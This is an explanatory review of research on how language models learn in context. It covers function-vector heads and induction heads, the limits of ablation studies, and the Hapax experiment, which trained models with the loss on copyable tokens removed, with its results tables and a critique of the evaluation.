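Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how several examples combine into one function vector. For each example, they blocked the final token from attending to all the other examples and recorded the resulting vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The sum also triggered the task nearly as well as the full vector.

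The weights depend on how clearly an example identifies the task. The pair "put, put" fits both the past tense and plain repetition, while "go, went" fits only the past tense. In prompts with ten examples, about a third of them unambiguous, the function vector heads gave the unambiguous ones 32% of their attention when examples could not exchange information and 61% when they could.

An induction head would favour the examples most similar to the query. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the query or example information that guides the final token's attention. In most of the ambiguous tasks, changing the query information altered how much attention the examples received in total, while changing the example information altered which ones received it. The exception was the capitalisation tasks, where the query also helped determine which examples received attention.

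A task can depend on some heads to identify the rule and on others to retrieve the item. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Switching off nine readout heads as well reduced accuracy to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model still needed the readout heads to turn it into an answer.

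The function vector scores also miss some heads that carry a task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model saw 16 examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and then followed the same rule on 86% of new sums. After the researchers removed six heads, it went back to ordinary addition on every sum. These heads work much like induction heads but carry the operation "add one" instead of a token, and none of them were function vector heads.

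### Attention on sentiment prompts in GPT2-XL

Minegishi and colleagues checked whether the final circuit in their small network had a counterpart in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. They used 872 film-review prompts, each with two labelled reviews and a third to classify. In every layer, they measured how much each label attended to the words of its review and how much the final token attended to the two labels, averaged over the layer's heads.

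Attention from labels to their reviews was highest in the early layers, and attention from the final token to the labels was higher in the middle and later layers. The two attention patterns appeared in the same order in the small network.

But an induction circuit has this order too. The measure sums the attention to both labels, so it doesn't show whether the final token attends more to the correct one. The researchers also didn't intervene on any heads. The result is compatible with copying, selecting a stored task, or a mixture of both.

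### Use in the finished model and need during training

Ablation shows how well the rest of a trained model performs without the normal output of certain heads. It can understate the role of those heads when others make up for the loss, as in the small network of Singh and colleagues. It can also overstate their role, because removing heads causes some general damage. Removing the induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score on repeated letters by 39.8 points, but removing a random 3% of heads from the same layers also lowered it by 11.6 points.

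Heads in a group can also have opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models into those that promote the right answer and those that counteract it. Removing the counteracting heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Ablating both kinds together measures only their net effect.

Switching off heads in a trained model does not show what the model needed to learn the task. A head may be important in the finished model even though training without it would have produced a replacement, as in Singh's retraining experiment.

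Conversely, ablating heads in a trained model may miss a mechanism that helped only early in training. If a head starts as an induction head and then becomes a function vector head, removing the remaining induction heads from the finished model does not show whether the earlier stage was necessary. Yin and Steinhardt therefore propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues have since run a related test, training language models with copying discouraged from the start.

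## Training language models with little incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss. One model in each pair was trained normally, while the other's loss left out tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted. If few-shot learning develops from copying, the second model should be much worse at tasks such as naming capitals. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

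### Which tokens count

Hapax masks a token, leaving it out of the loss, if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text the model is reading. Take the sentence "the cat saw a dog and the cat ran", with each word as one token. Hapax masks only the second "cat". The last three words show why:

| Word | Pair it completes | What copying would predict | Counts towards the loss |
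|---|---|---|---|
| the | "and the", new | Nothing, because "and" is new | Yes |
| cat | "the cat", seen before | "cat", correctly | No |
| ran | "cat ran", new | "saw", wrongly | Yes |

Masked tokens stay in the model's input, so the model can use them to predict later tokens. The first word of a repeated phrase still counts toward the loss, because the preceding text contains nothing an induction circuit could use to predict that a repetition is coming.

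Under this rule, correct copies don't reduce the loss, but wrong copies still raise it. Once "cat" has followed "the" in a text, predicting "cat" after "the" again in that text can't reduce the loss. Hapax therefore removes the reward for copying and also discourages repetition, which affects several of the results.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. They penalised the attention pattern of induction heads on random sequences, but the model still copied in ordinary text. When they applied the penalty to the training text itself, the model learned to copy by attending to a position one step away. They also reset the weights of any head whose induction score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. The models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss.

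### How much copying remained

The main models have a billion parameters and trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, of which Hapax masked 31.7%. A stricter variant, Thresholded-Hapax, masks 52.5% of the tokens because it also masks near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front.

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and Hapax 13.3%. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens masked as Hapax but at random, scored 93.5%. Loss on held-out text was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the control and 3.76 for Hapax. Hapax's results were therefore due to the type of token masked rather than the smaller amount of training signal. However, the researchers stopped training the control at step 5,000,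 so it doesn't show how random masking would affect few-shot tasks by the end of training.

At step 5,000, Hapax's accuracy on random sequences was 86% lower than the ordinary model's. By the end of training it was 66% lower, so Hapax had evidently regained some ability to copy. The stricter variant's accuracy was 89% lower than the ordinary model's at the end.

On repeated passages of natural text, Hapax copied less and less as training went on. The ordinary model tended to repeat itself when generating text, and GPT-4o-mini judged 84% of the ordinary model's 100 samples not fluent. Hapax's samples were more fluent.

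Accuracy also fell on extractive tasks, from 94.9% to 19.1% for picking the first of three words and from 72.0% to 19.9% for finding a person's name in a sentence. Hapax did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. The rule still rewards predicting a word that recurs in new surroundings, so training against repeated pairs seems to have weakened retrieval more generally.

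### Two tests of abstractive tasks

The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. They drew the examples at random in the standard test and excluded every example with the same answer as the query in the second. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the one-billion-parameter models.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | Hapax, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
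|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a significant difference in the standard test, and on 26 of 28 with matching answers excluded.

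The ordinary model scored 5.5 points lower when no example had the right answer, because in the standard test it had copied some answers from the examples. One task asks which of four instruments a musician plays. The model scored 23.9% on it in the standard test, about what it would get by copying the answer of a random example if the four instruments were equally common. It scored 0.0% when no example had the right answer.

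Hapax gained 2.6 points, probably for the opposite reason. In a few-shot prompt, every answer follows the same separator, such as a colon. In training, Hapax got no credit for predicting a token that had already followed a colon, so it learned to predict a new one there. This hurts its accuracy when the right answer has already appeared in the prompt and helps when it hasn't. When the task was to name an athlete's sport, Hapax's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.8% once none of the example answers matched the correct one.

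Şahin and colleagues conclude that label copying inflates the ordinary model's standard score. That seems right, but the second test favours a model that avoids repeats, because it makes every repeated answer wrong. Hapax's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% therefore probably overstates how much better it learned the tasks.

Tasks whose answers rarely recur give cleaner evidence, because the two tests are then nearly the same. Hapax formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. It also formed 76.6% of plurals correctly, against 63.9%, and named 42.3% of capitals, against 29.6%. Some of this lead may also come from avoiding repeats, since a model that answers "Athens" for Egypt has copied a wrong answer. But Hapax still had to learn the relation to answer "Cairo", and it did so with much less ability to copy.

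Accuracy also rose on most tasks when the prompt contained five examples instead of one, so the models were using the examples and not just inferring the task from the query.

The stricter variant averaged 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% in the second. It lost over half its training signal, and no random-masking control lost the same amount, so the low scores are hard to interpret. It still named 29.1% of capitals, almost as many as the ordinary model, although it could hardly copy random tokens. It was the best of the three at translation, scoring 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that its mask removes many similar words within one language but few pairs of words from different languages.

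### Classifying reviews and news

Hapax's largest drop was on the three sentence-level tasks, from 39.2% to 9.4% in the standard test. These tasks are identifying the topic of a news item (AG News), answering multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA), and classifying a film review as positive or negative (Sentiment).

Of these, Sentiment and AG News are probably the closest natural counterparts of the synthetic task. Each has a few recurring labels, and the prompt usually contains an example of the query's class with the right label beside it. CommonsenseQA fits less well. Two questions may both have "b" as the answer without having anything else in common, so finding a similar question doesn't help.

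Even in these two tasks, the model has to match texts by meaning, and the labels stay the same from prompt to prompt. The tasks are therefore closer to the synthetic versions with fixed labels and a lot of variation within each class than to Singh and colleagues' 2024 version.

A model can get much of the ordinary model's score without matching, by repeating the label of a random example. If the labels are equally common, this scores 50% on sentiment (two labels), 25% on AG News (four) and 20% on CommonsenseQA (five), or 32% on average. The drop to 9.4% therefore does not prove that language models classify by matching and copying.

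| Task | Repeating a random label | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50 | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| AG News | 25 | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.4 | 5.2 |

The ordinary model scored only about seven points above this level on average. It behaved more like Reddy's networks during the slow stage, when they guess among the labels present, than like a network with a finished induction circuit. Hapax scored far below this level because it avoids labels that have already appeared.

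Excluding matching answers in Sentiment leaves five examples that all have the wrong label, so the right answer is always the missing label. A Hapax model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 28.8% in the standard test and 86.7% in this one. It may have got many of these answers right by avoiding the label in the examples, without using the review.

The published scores don't establish how well Hapax can tell a positive review from a negative one. A fairer test would show both labels equally often and compare the probabilities the model gives them, since any tendency to repeat or avoid labels would then affect both about equally.

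### What token-loss difference measures

Hapax also separates few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks from token-loss difference, although the two usually improve in the same training run. In two supplementary runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference rose to 0.45 by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. At roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, this peak came after about 3.4 billion tokens, within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion in which induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues.

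Hapax's token-loss difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning it predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This makes sense if Hapax gives a low probability to tokens that would repeat an earlier pair, because many more pairs have occurred by the 500th token and the text is more likely to repeat one of them.

The researchers then repeated the measurement using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied. On these texts, the ordinary model improved gradually, without the sudden rise, and its token-loss difference no longer differed significantly from Hapax's.

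In the supplementary runs, both Hapax and the ordinary model scored below 3% on abstractive tasks without matching answers until step 3,000, well after the ordinary model's token-loss difference had peaked. From then on, they improved together. This timing also suggests that the sudden formation of induction heads is not a necessary step towards these abilities, since Hapax should otherwise have fallen behind.

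Olsson and colleagues favoured token-loss difference partly because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. The Hapax results show that it depends heavily on how repetitive the text is, and that taking away the reward for copying prevents its sudden rise. Other evidence also ties this rise to induction. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention keys to make matching easier, the rise came earlier in models with more than one layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

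However, selecting tokens that cannot be copied biases the comparison against the ordinary model, because predicting a repeat is always wrong on these tokens. If the ordinary model gives the repeat a probability of 0.3 that it would otherwise have spread proportionally over the other tokens, its loss is higher by −log 0.7, or about 0.36. Hapax had a lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, but some of this advantage may come from ruling out repeats rather than from better use of the context. The same bias could hide part of the ordinary model's improvement when its induction heads formed.

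### The heads that formed anyway

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached an induction score above 80%. Their scores rose abruptly early in training and later declined. Only one head in the Hapax model passed 80%, and its score rose gradually.

Many of the remaining heads found the match without copying it. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest induction scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. One would expect this from training that penalises wrong copies and does not reward correct ones. The induction score measures only attention, so it overstates how much these heads copy.

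Matching may have survived because part of the circuit has other uses. A previous-token head also helps a model join the pieces of a word that is split into several tokens. To test whether such a head could produce matching by itself, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest induction score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but the heads that responded most were among the top five in the finished ordinary model. Some heads therefore seem to have a slight tendency to match before training.

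Function vector heads still developed under Hapax, and removing them hurt abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores. The concept-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues described also formed, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. Function vector heads can therefore develop without the usual abrupt rise of strong induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, and conjectured that induction makes the function vector mechanism easier to learn. That may still be true, because Hapax did not eliminate matching entirely, and the little that remained could have helped.

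The first half of the induction circuit may also matter more than the second. Removing two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy close to zero. The Hapax models' accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers removed such heads, which suggests that these models spread the work over more of the network. Hapax discourages copying but not storing the previous token, so the experiment can't show that abstractive learning is possible without previous-token heads. In the three-labeling task of Minegishi and colleagues, the final circuit used a previous-token head even though copying could not supply the answer.

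The way a model is built also affects how much its few-shot learning relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary, a grown and a looped model, each with 36 layers of computation and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Removing a large share of the induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three. Growing and looping a network thus increase the reliance on induction heads, which Hapax reduces by changing which data count in training.

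### Larger models and independent evidence

With 2.8 billion parameters, Hapax averaged 25.2% on abstractive tasks in the standard test, against 23.0% for the ordinary model, and 30.3% against 18.4% in the test without matching answers. It named 61.4% of capitals, against 48.7%. Both models trained on 52.4 billion tokens, which is reasonable for their size but much less than current language models use. Şahin and colleagues caution that abilities that appear only in larger models, or that need more complex reasoning, might develop differently.

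Many of the individual scores are too low to be informative. For example, the one-billion-parameter models found antonyms 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, and translated from Polish correctly about 2% of the time. If neither model can do a task, we can't tell from comparing them whether copying would have helped. The stronger evidence comes from about half a dozen tasks, such as capitals, plurals and past tenses, where at least one of the models often succeeded.

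The main results for the smaller model come from a single random seed. The two supplementary runs, which used other seeds, different hardware and a different number format, lasted 18,000 steps and showed the same overall pattern. The ordinary models had eight and nine heads with induction scores above 80%, while the Hapax models had one and two. The suppression of induction heads is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one seed, though the exact differences on individual tasks are less certain.

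No independent group seems to have repeated the full experiment as of early December 2026. In the closest work, *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained two-layer models with three million parameters and no feedforward layers. They estimated how strongly changing each token's weight in the loss would affect each attention head. Based on these estimates, they gave the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

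With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. These experiments select tokens differently from Hapax but support the first half of its result, that induction heads depend on how much training rewards a model for predicting repeated text. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, so the evidence that abstractive abilities survive still comes only from the models of Şahin and colleagues.
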